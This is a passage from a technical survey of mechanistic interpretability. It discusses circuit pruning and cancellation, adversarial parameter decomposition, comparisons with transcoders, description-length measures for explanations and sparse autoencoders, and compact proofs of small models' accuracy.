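The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits captured only the second rule and gave the right answer almost no probability on same-gender pairs. The circuits looked equally good on the prompts used to find them, but some would lead a reader to predict failures that the model doesn't have.

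### Cancellation and rescaling

Pruning can produce such circuits because it ablates many parts at once. Suppose four parts contribute +1, +5, −3 and −2 to the logit difference, for a total of +1. Ablating the last three together leaves the total at +1 because their effects cancel, so the first part alone looks like a perfectly faithful circuit. But each of the three discarded parts affects the answer. Ablating only the +5 part, for example, would lower the total to −4.

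A network with thousands of small nodes has a huge number of groups of nodes that could be discarded, and the search selects a group whose removal gives the desired output. The search can also keep parts whose contributions add up to an answer the full model would never give. This probably helps explain how pruning found a circuit for the nonsense task.

Layer normalisation, the division by the residual stream's size that accounts for some self-repair, also makes small circuits look better. Suppose the stream has a component of 4 towards the right answer and 3 in an unrelated direction. Its length is 5, so the component towards the answer is 0.8 after division. If a circuit writes only a tenth of each component, 0.4 and 0.3, the length is 0.5. The component towards the answer is still 0.8 after division, even though the circuit supplies only a tenth of the original support for the answer.

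When the researcher held the divisors at their values from the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Holding the divisors fixed helped the larger of two models generalise to same-gender pairs but made the smaller one generalise worse. Preventing the rescaling is therefore sensible but doesn't by itself make a circuit faithful.

These results are evidence against the pruning method, but they don't settle whether sparse training is a good idea. The researcher also mostly used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation in the original work, and later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful. With mean ablation, the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. The sixteenfold advantage of sparse models might survive a stricter search, but the original comparison can't show this because both sets of circuits came from the same kind of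 pruning. The bracket explanation is better supported because its predictions held in the unpruned model.

### Parts that one can remove in any combination

One way to prevent cancellation is to require that unneeded parts be removable in any combination, including one at a time or only partly. In the example with four parts, all three parts that cancel would then count as needed. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used this requirement to divide an ordinary model into new parts. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits the model's weights, whereas SAEs and transcoders approximate its activations.

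The method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a rank-one part that measures how strongly the input points along a direction v and adds that multiple of a direction u to the output. A matrix can have more of these parts than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that overlap. A remainder term, which training keeps small, makes the sum exact.

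A separate network estimates the importance g of every part at every token, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (fully needed). During training, the researchers multiply each part by a mask:

mask = g + (1 − g) · r

Here r can be anything from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays fully on, while a part with an importance of 0 can have any strength. The researchers choose r at random in some runs of the model and use gradient ascent in others to search for the values that do the most damage. In both cases, training keeps the output close to the original model's and penalises the total importance, so that as few parts as possible count as needed.

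An additional penalty discourages parts that the model needs very often. One part needed half the time receives a larger penalty than the total for two parts each needed a quarter of the time. Without this penalty, the method sometimes combined two unrelated computations in one part.

Bushnaq and colleagues explain the strict rule with an imaginary decomposition that has one part for every training text. Each part reproduces the model's output on its own text, and the method marks it as needed only there. Removing all the other parts gives a perfect match to the model's output, but the decomposition is only a lookup table, like an SAE with a separate feature for every activation. It fails the rule because turning on some of the parts for other texts would ruin the output.

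The rule also makes it possible to combine explanations. If one set of parts explains one prompt and a different set explains another, a model containing both sets should still answer both prompts correctly. Without this property, many short explanations of single prompts might fail when combined.

### What 205 parts recover

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on general text. They split 24 weight matrices into parts, of which about 10,000 remained in use. An average of 205 parts, about 2% of those in use, were active at each token position.

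The table shows how the model's loss changes as the masks become more restrictive. The last column gives the pretraining compute recovered, defined here as the point in the model's own training when it had the same loss.

| Parts left on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
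| All parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The average of 205 counts every part with an importance above 0, so the matching figure for compute recovered is 12%. The 27% figure comes from runs in which the supposedly unneeded parts were still at about half strength on average. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their range of 8% to 27% with the 10% that a dictionary recovered when it replaced one layer of GPT-4. Decomposing a whole model is harder than replacing one layer, but the models are so different that the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

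The figure of 205 also excludes the computation that chooses the parts. The importance network has roughly 540 million parameters, according to its published dimensions, about eight times as many as the model it helps explain. Researchers can study the selected parts without understanding that network, but the short list doesn't include a rule for predicting which parts a new prompt will require.

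The decomposition only partly meets its requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging masks, applying the same masks across 128 sequences, and then measured the KL divergence from the original model.

| Search steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

Assigning the same probability to every token in the model's vocabulary would give a divergence of at most 10.8. The results for 160 and 320 steps are therefore much worse than random guessing, even though the search could remove only parts that the method classifies as unneeded.

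Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete resistance to such searches would be too strict. Suppose a model has 1,000 inactive computations that each add a little noise to the output, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01. The noise normally cancels. A search that removes all the negative contributions would leave a total of +5, even though no single computation matters. Bushnaq and colleagues would still prefer to call these computations inactive. Using the same masks for many sequences makes it harder to exploit noise in any one of them, but they have no satisfactory rule for how much resistance is enough. They suggest requiring resistance to the kinds of ablation that people are likely to perform in practice.

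### Six parts or 150

The stricter rule's effect on length is clearest for a single prompt. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the parts behind this prediction twice, once removing all unneeded parts and once using masks chosen either at random or to do damage.

| | Simple removal | Random and damaging masks |
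|---|---|---|
| Parts in the circuit | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her", original model | 0.586 | 0.586 |
| Probability with needed parts only | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability under the most damaging masks found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Four of the six parts carry the gender of "princess" to the next position, and the other two detect the verb "lost" and promote pronouns that might follow it. The same six parts also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". By the usual test, this is a short circuit that does the task, has a plausible explanation and generalises somewhat.

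The original model gives "her" a much lower probability than the six-part circuit does. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six parts are enough to promote "her", but the circuit omits the parts that hold back other predictions. The 150-part circuit is much more robust to damaging masks, though it is even more overconfident when everything else is off. If fidelity means matching the model's probability, neither circuit is faithful in isolation. The larger circuit is better evidence of which parts affect the prediction, while the smaller one is better read as a description of two important routes.

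A second example makes it unlikely that the strict test just exaggerates small effects. On a prompt that ends "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the parts that write the second attention layer's output lowers this to 0.015 in the original model. In a circuit found with damaging masks, the same removal lowers it to 0.021 under those masks. But if one runs only the circuit's needed parts and removes this output, the probability stays at about 1. From the simple test, one would therefore wrongly conclude that the attention layer hardly matters.

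The strict circuit for ">" has 158 parts, compared with 14 for the circuit found by simple removal. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the main routes through both of their examples but didn't try to explain every part. The stricter search also gives a longer list for the corresponding sentence about a prince, with 160 parts, 95 of which appear in the same positions in the princess circuit. This overlap suggests that explanations of related prompts could share much of their length, even though each prompt needs far more than six parts.

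### Attention that spans several heads

The new parts can also shorten an explanation when the old units split up one computation. Researchers usually treat an attention head as a single unit, but a rank-one part of a layer's query or key weights can cover all the heads in that layer. In the second layer of the model, which has six heads, Bushnaq and colleagues found no query or key part confined to one head.

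One head in this layer attends mostly to the previous token, so the usual label would be "previous token head". Several other heads also attend to recent tokens, though less strongly. The researchers traced this behaviour to one query part and one key part, both active on nearly all tokens, which match most strongly at short distances in several heads at once. Ablating the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that normally attend to them, while ablating any other query part made no noticeable difference.

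The same query part also works with a key part that responds to punctuation, line breaks and words such as "and". Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that vary between heads. A head can therefore take part in several behaviours, each of which can involve several heads. A list of heads would repeat the same computation several times and label each head with only some of what it does.

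Much of the length of the name-task circuit came from heads in the same class that could replace one another. Some of them might be slices of a computation that rank-one parts would describe once, but this is a conjecture, because Bushnaq and colleagues didn't decompose GPT-2 small. They also found only weak evidence about what information the heads move from recent tokens. The heads seem to read mostly different information. If so, merging them into one "previous token" mechanism would explain where they attend but lose detail about what they copy.

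In a third, more specific example, one query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It matches a key part for "it" and another for "there", "here" and "it". The pairs mainly detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is", and they work mostly through one head, with a smaller contribution from another. But the pair that detects "it is" often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, so the label "finds the subject of the verb" would overstate what it does.

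### Where the advantage over transcoders disappears

Bushnaq and colleagues compared their parts with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers of the same model with each and measuring how much the loss rose. The loss rose less with their parts for a given number of active units. This held whether they counted units per weight matrix, adjusted the count for differences in how the methods cover an MLP layer, or counted the parameters in the active units. But the comparison favoured their method, because they had trained their parts to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's output.

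They then trained new transcoders to preserve the final output, in three ways. In the first, every transcoder received the original model's activations. In the second, each received activations that contained the errors of earlier transcoders. In the third, they trained the transcoder for each layer with all the other layers intact. The table shows the rise in loss for transcoders with a separate dictionary per layer, when the test conditions matched the training conditions and when they didn't.

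| Method | Matching test | Different test |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | about 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 0.32 at best | about 1.6–2.2 |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | about 0.13–0.19 | about 0.56–0.99 |
| Parameter decomposition | about 0.32–0.42 | about 0.32–0.42 |

Parameter decomposition loses its advantage when the transcoders are tested under the conditions they were trained for, where the best ones raise the loss by less. The transcoders' results get much worse under other conditions, which suggests that they learned partly to compensate for particular errors, not just to imitate the MLP layers. Parameter decomposition gives similar results in every test because its parts are pieces of the original weights and still pass through the original nonlinear functions. This stability supports its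 mechanistic faithfulness, but its loss of 0.32 or more is not negligible.

The method also seems less likely to use unnecessary parts when the researcher allows for more of them. Transcoders with larger dictionaries use most of their extra features, often by splitting a broad feature into several narrow ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave their method between half and four times the usual number of parts, it always used about 6,500 to 7,000, counting only those active at least once in a million tokens.

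The parts themselves are less consistent. The researchers trained the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each part to its closest counterpart, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical directions. Similarity averaged 0.48 for the directions that parts write and 0.52 for those they read, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained to preserve the final output scored slightly lower, but ordinary transcoders with a separate dictionary per layer reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a model may have many equally faithful decompositions.

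## Measuring an explanation in bits

Researchers have measured explanations in heads, edges, features and rank-one parts, and none of these counts converts into another. There is no exchange rate between length and faithfulness either, so nobody can say how many extra edges a gain of 0.05 is worth. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Rissanen introduced in 1978 for choosing between statistical models, measures both length and error in bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives the standard form:

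total length = L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model M, and L(D | M) is the number needed to state the data D to someone who already has M. The best model has the smallest total. In interpretability, the explanation is the model and the network's behaviour or activations are the data, so the second term is the number of bits needed to correct whatever the explanation gets wrong.

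### The cost of being wrong

Suppose the data are which of the two names GPT-2 small scores higher on each of Wang and colleagues' 100,000 prompts. Without an explanation, this takes one bit per prompt, or 100,000 bits. The description "it names the other person" takes 200 bits at 8 bits per character, and it is right 99.3% of the time. If p is the share of errors, an efficient code can list them in about

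H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per prompt. For p = 0.007 this is 0.06, or about 6,000 bits for all the prompts, so the total falls from 100,000 bits to about 6,200.

A more detailed explanation that reduced the errors to 0.2% would need only about 2,100 bits of corrections, so it would be worth using if it added fewer than 3,900 bits to the description. With 1,000 prompts instead of 100,000, the same improvement would save only 39 bits of corrections. The best balance between brevity and fidelity therefore depends on the amount of data.

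The same approach works for a model's full output distribution. Dividing a KL divergence in nats by 0.693 gives the average number of extra bits needed to encode a token drawn from the model's distribution with a code designed for the circuit's distribution. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found a mean divergence of 0.59 for the name circuit, which is 0.85 bits per prompt.

MDL doesn't determine what counts as data. The five-word description in the example above does very well, although it gives no mechanism. Describing which heads produce the behaviour would take more bits and correct few of the answers. Describing the mechanism shortens the total only if the data also include the model's internal activations, or its behaviour when researchers intervene on it.

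Researchers also have to choose a code, since the same phrase can be short in one code and long in another. Prequential coding, a version of MDL, doesn't encode the model explicitly, so it can't measure the length of an explanation meant to be read. Many researchers set a maximum error and look for the shortest description within that limit, rather than adding the two terms together. Elimadi's comparison of two copies of GPT-2 small showed that changing the limit can change which model looks simpler.

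### Naming 88 features out of 10 million

The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model has 10 million features, and an average of 88 are active on each token. Naming one feature takes log₂(10,000,000), or about 23.3 bits, so listing 88 takes 2,046 bits. Because the order of the list doesn't matter, a code that ignores it saves log₂(88!), or 446 bits. That leaves about 1,600 bits per token.

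This list doesn't include how strongly each feature is active, which adds 616 bits at 7 bits per feature. The reader also needs the dictionary. Suppose, for illustration, that the residual stream has 1,000 dimensions and that each feature has ten directions, one that it reads and nine that it writes at different layers. At 8 bits per number, a feature takes 80,000 bits and the dictionary 800 billion. Spread over a billion tokens, the dictionary adds 800 bits per token, less than the list of active features. Explaining a single prompt requires only the directions of the active features, but these still take about 7 million bits per token.

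A one-sentence explanation is far shorter than a list of the active features. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", it might be "the model takes the first letters of Digital, Analytics and Group and joins them". That sentence covers the whole prompt in 80 characters, or 640 bits uncompressed. Naming the active features would take about 12,800 bits for a prompt of eight tokens.

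But the story and the list describe different data. A reader could predict "DAG" from the story but couldn't work out which 88 features were active on any token. Encoding those activations would still take nearly all of the 1,600 bits per token, as corrections to the story. Most of the feature list is unnecessary if the explanation only has to encode the model's answer. The story's length also leaves out the dictionary needed to decode it, because the reader already knows English.

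### Fewer active features, longer descriptions

To compare SAEs by description length, Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine one person sending activations to another, who rebuilds them with the SAE's decoder. The cost per token is at most about

L0 · (B + log₂ D)

where B is the number of bits per strength and D is the number of features in the dictionary. The formula leaves out the decoder, because the sender transmits it only once and its share of the cost shrinks as the number of activations grows.

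Larger dictionaries usually need fewer active features (a lower L0) for the same error, but each one takes more bits to identify. With 16,384 features and 7-bit strengths, describing an active feature takes 21 bits. Doubling the dictionary raises this to 22, so the total description gets shorter only if L0 falls by more than about 4.5%. Researchers can therefore use description length, but not L0 alone, to decide when to stop enlarging the dictionary.

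Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the formula with the GPT-2 dictionary that has 65 active features out of 25,000 and needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activation values directly takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one feature for every possible 128-token text needs only one active feature, but naming it takes 1,999 bits. The paper gives a total of 13,993 bits, apparently because the calculation multiplies two terms that the formula adds. Adding them gives 2,006 bits, which is still more than the GPT-2 dictionary needs but less than sending the activations directly takes.

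The researchers also acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the SAE misses 7% of the variance. A standard result on lossy compression implies that about 1,470 bits per token are enough to send 768 values with an error of that size, if the code handles many tokens together. The SAE's figure would fall to about 1,100 bits if the code ignored the order of the features. Much of the nearly fourfold saving over the direct method therefore comes from tolerating a larger error.

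Minimising L0 can also split concepts unnecessarily. Suppose an activation can contain two concepts, A and B, each present 10% of the time. One SAE has a feature for each. Another has three features, for A alone, B alone and both together. The reconstructions are identical, but the second SAE always has the lower L0, because it uses one feature instead of two when both concepts are present. The table applies the paper's formulas to two cases.

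| How often A and B occur together | L0, two features | L0, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

When A and B are independent, the third feature lowers L0 but makes the description slightly longer. When they usually occur together, it makes the description shorter, so MDL favours the split. These results depend on coding each feature separately. A code that used the relationships between features would need the same number of bits for either SAE. Ayonrinde and colleagues code features separately because they want people to understand each feature without considering all the others, a property they call independent additivity.

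They do allow features to form a hierarchy. Suppose 20% of texts mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. With separate features for "bird" and "other animal", L0 is 0.2 and the description length is 0.94 bits. If we instead send whether the text mentions an animal and then, only if it does, whether it mentions a bird, L0 rises to 0.3 but the description length falls to 0.92 bits.

The only experiment used images of handwritten digits, not a language model's activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities to the same reconstruction error, rounded the feature strengths as coarsely as that error allowed, and compared description lengths. SAEs with few active features and large dictionaries learned nearly whole digits, while those with many active features and small dictionaries learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description was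 between these extremes, and its features resembled pen strokes that could be part of several digits. The result is encouraging, but the researchers judged the features by looking at samples, and language has few units as obvious as strokes are for digits. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training many SAEs to select one.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses a fuller count on the vision model DINOv3, one that includes the bits for the remaining error and for a share of the dictionary. It compares ordinary SAEs with dictionaries whose units are small groups of directions that become active together. The grouped dictionaries needed fewer bits at every width and sparsity compared, and groups of two to four directions needed the fewest. This fits the earlier evidence that some concepts lie along curves, which a list of separate directions describes inefficiently.

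*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) measures an explanation's size by the number of active features and leaves out the dictionary, which it treats as shared infrastructure. Under this rule, a lookup table with one feature per activation would give explanations of the smallest possible size with no error.

### A short list of weights is not a short computation

SAEs give short descriptions of activations, but a researcher may prefer a short description of the weights that produce them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, used MDL to motivate attribution-based parameter decomposition, a predecessor of the adversarial method. Here too, the components should add up to the original weights and few should be needed on any input, but a component can combine several rank-one parts. If there are C components and each strength takes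 α bits, the cost for one input is the sum, over the active components, of

log₂ C + α · rank

The first term is the number of bits needed to name the component. The second increases with the component's rank, the number of rank-one matrices needed to build it. The formula excludes the bits needed to state the components' weights.

The formula also determines when to merge components. Suppose C is 1,024, α is 8, and two rank-one components are each active on 10% of inputs. Kept separate, each takes 18 bits when active, for a combined average of 3.6 bits per input. Merged, they take 26 bits whenever either is needed. Merging lowers the average to 2.9 bits if the two nearly always occur together, so that at least one is needed on 11% of inputs, but raises it to 4.7 bits if they seldom do and at least one is needed on 18%.

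When α is 64 instead of 8, even the pair that nearly always occurs together takes slightly fewer bits to describe when kept separate, 14.8 rather than 15.2. When α is zero, all the components merge and the method returns the original network. Braun and colleagues therefore treat α as a setting for how finely to divide the network. Researchers can use MDL to apply that setting but not to choose its value.

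In practice, the method minimises smoother substitutes for the number of active components and their ranks. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models with only small errors. It was less reliable on a fourth, hand-coded network. Small changes to the training settings had large effects there, and the researchers reported a favourable run chosen from many.

Bushnaq and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, object that a short list of the weights used on an input isn't a short account of the computation. Suppose two parts feed the same neuron. The list has two entries whether the neuron works as an AND gate or an OR gate, so the reader also needs to know how the nonlinear function combines them. In their four-layer language model, an average of 205 parts are active at each token position, so 20,910 pairs could interact. Their preliminary results suggest the interactions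 are simpler than the worst case, but the researchers consider this evidence far from definitive.

They know of no general measure of how simple a part's computation is. They treat low rank and infrequent use as stand-ins that may fail in ways nobody has identified yet. A decomposition could therefore have a very short description by their count and still be hard to explain.

They are also willing to give up some fidelity for brevity. A description that omits the parts classified as inactive is only "mostly" faithful, but it is much shorter and predicts nearly every case of interest, so they usually consider the trade worthwhile. They suggest that a future version could estimate how much each part matters on a continuous scale. The same decomposition could then provide a short, simplified description or a longer, more accurate one, depending on what the reader needs.

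### Adding the cost of interpretation

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, include the work of interpreting the parts in the total. They draw a model as components connected by wires, and define its compositional description length as

L(wiring) + sum of L(component) + L(interpretation)

The first two terms are structural and depend only on the model and how one divides it. The third is the length of a method for translating what the components do into a form people can understand, and it varies with the reader's knowledge and goals.

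Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on the error and minimise the explanation's length within it. A reader must be able to use the explanation of each component to reconstruct what it does to within that limit. This requirement is stricter than matching the model's output, and it rules out empty labels such as "a mathematical function".

The example is a small classifier that turns 64 inputs into scores for two animals and two colours. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each component or wire counts as 16.

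| Version | Components and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour paths share a component | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Separate animal and colour paths | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The most readable version is also the shortest here. Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact number of bits assigned to each part matters less than which version is shorter, but changing those numbers can also change which version is shorter. If each component or wire took 80 bits, the single component would be the shortest at 2,288 bits, compared with 2,320 for the separate paths. They also don't calculate how many bits the interpretation takes, arguing only that separating the paths doesn't increase that number.

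They prove that the shortest statement of an explanation is never longer than the compositional description length. The components, the wiring and the interpretation method are together one way of stating the explanation, because anyone who has them can work it out. But lowering this upper bound doesn't necessarily make the shortest statement shorter. If the bound falls from 2,000 bits to 1,500, the shortest statement could still have grown from 300 bits to 400.

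A simpler structure lowers the total only if it saves more bits than it adds to the interpretation. Gauderis and colleagues show that this always happens under a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures that are easier to interpret. But designing such a code requires knowing which structures people find easy to interpret. The paper suggests sparsity, low dimensionality and hierarchy as reasonable guesses.

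### What the reader knows and can follow

Bits measure how much a writer has to tell the reader, not how much the reader understands. In the hunger circuit, identifying the 11 neurons takes about 143 bits, while the 88-character, one-sentence summary takes about 700 bits uncompressed. The summary is nearly five times as long, but a person will find it much more useful because it relies on what they already know about hunger and food.

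A description can also be complete but too hard to use. A few lines of code may determine a billion steps of calculation that nobody can follow. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that standard description length assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, which is a poor model of a person. They point to epiplexity, a recent measure meant for observers with limited computing power.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, treat simplicity as one of several virtues that make an explanation more likely to be true. They distinguish three kinds of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation refers to, conciseness is its description length given what the reader already knows, and Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that could produce it. L0 measures parsimony, and the sum of weights and wires in the classifier example measures conciseness.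 These two measures can rank the same explanations differently, as they did for the split features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the right measure of simplicity for interpretability as an open question.

They nevertheless write that description length solved three problems for SAEs: unnecessary feature splitting, the choice of dictionary size, and the lack of a unique set of features. This claim is too strong, because the evidence for the proposal, also led by Ayonrinde, consists of small worked examples and one experiment on digits. MDL favoured splitting in one of the two cases above. Choosing the SAE with the fewest bits also doesn't guarantee that another training run would find the same features.

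One of their other virtues is closely related to MDL. An explanation is hard to vary if small edits can't improve

log(accuracy) − complexity

If complexity is measured in bits and the logarithm is base 2, maximising this is the same as minimising the total bits for the explanation and its errors. But a hard-to-vary explanation only has to beat its close neighbours, so a completely different one could still be shorter or more accurate.

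The total doesn't measure some of the virtues. One is being mechanistic, which requires an explanation to describe a chain of causes inside the model. "It names the other person" doesn't do this, however few bits it takes. Another is fruitfulness, or success on data the explanation's writers didn't have. Researchers used an account of the bracket circuit to predict that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. They couldn't have predicted this from a list of the model's past answers, even though the list and the account could have the same total length on those answers.

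## What proofs show about the trade-off and its limits

Most of the fidelity scores described so far are averages over sampled prompts, so they can't rule out failures on prompts that nobody tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use explanations to prove that a model's accuracy over all possible inputs is at least some number b. The proof combines a calculation of b from the model's weights with a general argument that this calculation never overestimates any model's accuracy. They judge an explanation by how many arithmetic operations the calculation takes and how close b is to the true accuracy.

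Two proofs about a model's accuracy need no explanation of how the model works. One states that accuracy is at least 0, which takes no work to prove. The other runs the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most work. A good explanation should give a proof that is far shorter than the exhaustive one, meaning it takes far less computation, and still guarantees most of the accuracy.

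### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP layers. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could check every one.

The explanation fits in one sentence, which is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. A number five below the largest therefore gets about 1/480 as much attention as the largest.

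The longest proof after the exhaustive one uses little of this. It relies on a head's output being a weighted average of what the head copies from each position. Suppose the largest number is 50 and the last is 30. If the model is right when all the other numbers are 10, and also when they are all 20, then it is provably right when they are a mix of 10s and 20s. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers. The researchers call it the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It counts an input as an error whenever one of the related checks fails, even if the model gets that input right.

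Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. Numbers well below the largest get so little attention that one can assume the head copies the most harmful thing possible from them, without checking each one. The table shows averages over the 151 models, with operations and unexplained dimensions rounded to powers of two.

| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
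| Every input | 0.999 | 141 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 34 million | 16,384 |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2.1 million | 8,192 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 0.675 | 4.2 million | 4,096 |
| Quadratic attention | 0.316 | 2.1 million | 4,096 |

The cubic proof takes about a four-millionth of the work of the exhaustive one, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowers the bound by 25 points.

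The last column measures how much of the model each proof leaves unexplained. It counts the values, or dimensions, that one would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour completely, assuming that the structure used in the proof is right. The exhaustive proof uses no structure, so it needs 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs. The cubic proof needs only five tables with 12,800 entries in total. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, but the relationship is loose. For example, simplifying the attention calculation in the sub-cubic proof halved the unexplained dimensions but doubled the number of operations.

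A more faithful explanation can also improve a proof's guarantee without lengthening the proof. Some proofs treat the head's attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to. Proofs of the same type gave higher guarantees for those of the 151 models where this is closer to the truth.

### Why small errors ruin a worst-case guarantee

A guarantee of 0.702 doesn't mean that the explanation accounts for 70% of the model's behaviour. For example, the explanation ignores the order of the numbers, which slightly affects attention. When Gross and colleagues set this effect to zero, average accuracy barely changed, from 99.92% to 99.93%, so an ordinary ablation test would find no loss. But a proof has to allow for the most damaging values it can't rule out, an approach the researchers call pessimal ablation.

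Much of the loss comes from treating parts separately when they vary together. Suppose one part contributes −5 on some inputs and +5 on the rest, while another part always contributes the opposite. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −10. Gross and colleagues avoid some of this loss by moving whatever depends on a shared input into one term before taking the minimums. Without this correction, the sub-cubic guarantee falls from 0.702 to 0.349. They could make the correction because they knew which parts of the model vary with which inputs.

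The researchers knew of no such structure for other errors. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Approximating the product by its main direction leaves only a small error. But approximating each matrix first, and assuming that the errors combine in the worst possible way, gives an error bound orders of magnitude too large, which makes the accuracy guarantee useless.

Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up in real networks. If they are right, a short explanation can be accurate in practice without having a short proof. They suggest that researchers might have to accept heuristic guarantees about typical cases. Even in these tiny models, they couldn't find a much shorter proof for the copying step. Their proofs also revealed nothing fundamentally new about how the models work.

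### Permutations and learned features

Proofs can help researchers choose between rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier papers had given conflicting accounts of how such networks work, and neither led to a useful guarantee.

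Wu and colleagues found a symmetry that both earlier explanations had missed. For any pair of rearrangements, the network's score for a candidate answer depends almost entirely on how that candidate differs from the right answer. In an idealised network with exactly this symmetry, the right answer beats the best wrong answer by the same margin on every pair. One can therefore calculate the margin once and then put an upper bound on how far the real network departs from the ideal one. The resulting proof was three times faster than checking all 14,400 pairs, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks.

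This is good evidence for the new explanation in those networks. For the other 55%, the weaker guarantees may mean that the explanation is less accurate or just that the proof's bound is too loose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four interpretability methods against their list of explanatory virtues. They consider compact proofs promising because this method takes many of the virtues into account. Jaburi also worked on the permutation study.

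Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary whose features reconstruct the activations of many layers at once. The error limit for each layer is

limit = K · (limit for the previous layer) + new error

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit is 0.03 after two layers and 10.23 after ten. The real error may be far smaller, because it is unlikely that every layer magnifies it as much as possible. With current crosscoders, the limits are too large to guarantee anything about a whole model, although they are informative for a single MLP layer.

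Some of the new error arises because several features feed the same neuron, and the neuron's response to all of them together isn't the sum of its responses to each. In a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of a neuron's total feature input on average. A training penalty raised this to 80% but also increased reconstruction loss by 20%. With a weaker penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the middle layer preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. Dictionaries trained this way should be easier to use in proofs, but nobody has yet used one to obtain a useful guarantee for a whole language model.

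### How many bits a given accuracy requires

A weak guarantee may only mean that nobody has found a better proof. Proving that short explanations must be less faithful requires showing this for every possible short explanation, including those nobody has thought of. A counting argument can do this for some sets of functions.

Suppose any two of N functions are more than 2ε apart. A description specifies one function, which can be within ε of at most one of the N, because any two functions within ε of it would be at most 2ε apart. Describing all N functions to within ε therefore takes N different descriptions. There are fewer than 2^m descriptions shorter than m bits, so at least one of the functions needs about log₂ N bits.

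A similar argument works for average error. Suppose a model's behaviour consists of 1,000 independent yes/no facts, each equally likely to be yes or no. Stating them all takes 1,000 bits. If a description gets a share p of them wrong, listing its mistakes takes about 1,000 · H(p) bits, where H is the formula used earlier to price errors in description length. The description and the corrections together determine all the facts, so they must total at least 1,000 bits on average. The description alone therefore needs at least

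1,000 · (1 − H(p)) bits

| Error rate | Minimum bits | Extra bits per error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 | – |
| 25% | 189 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 531 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 919 | 4.3 |
| 0% | 1,000 | 8.1 |

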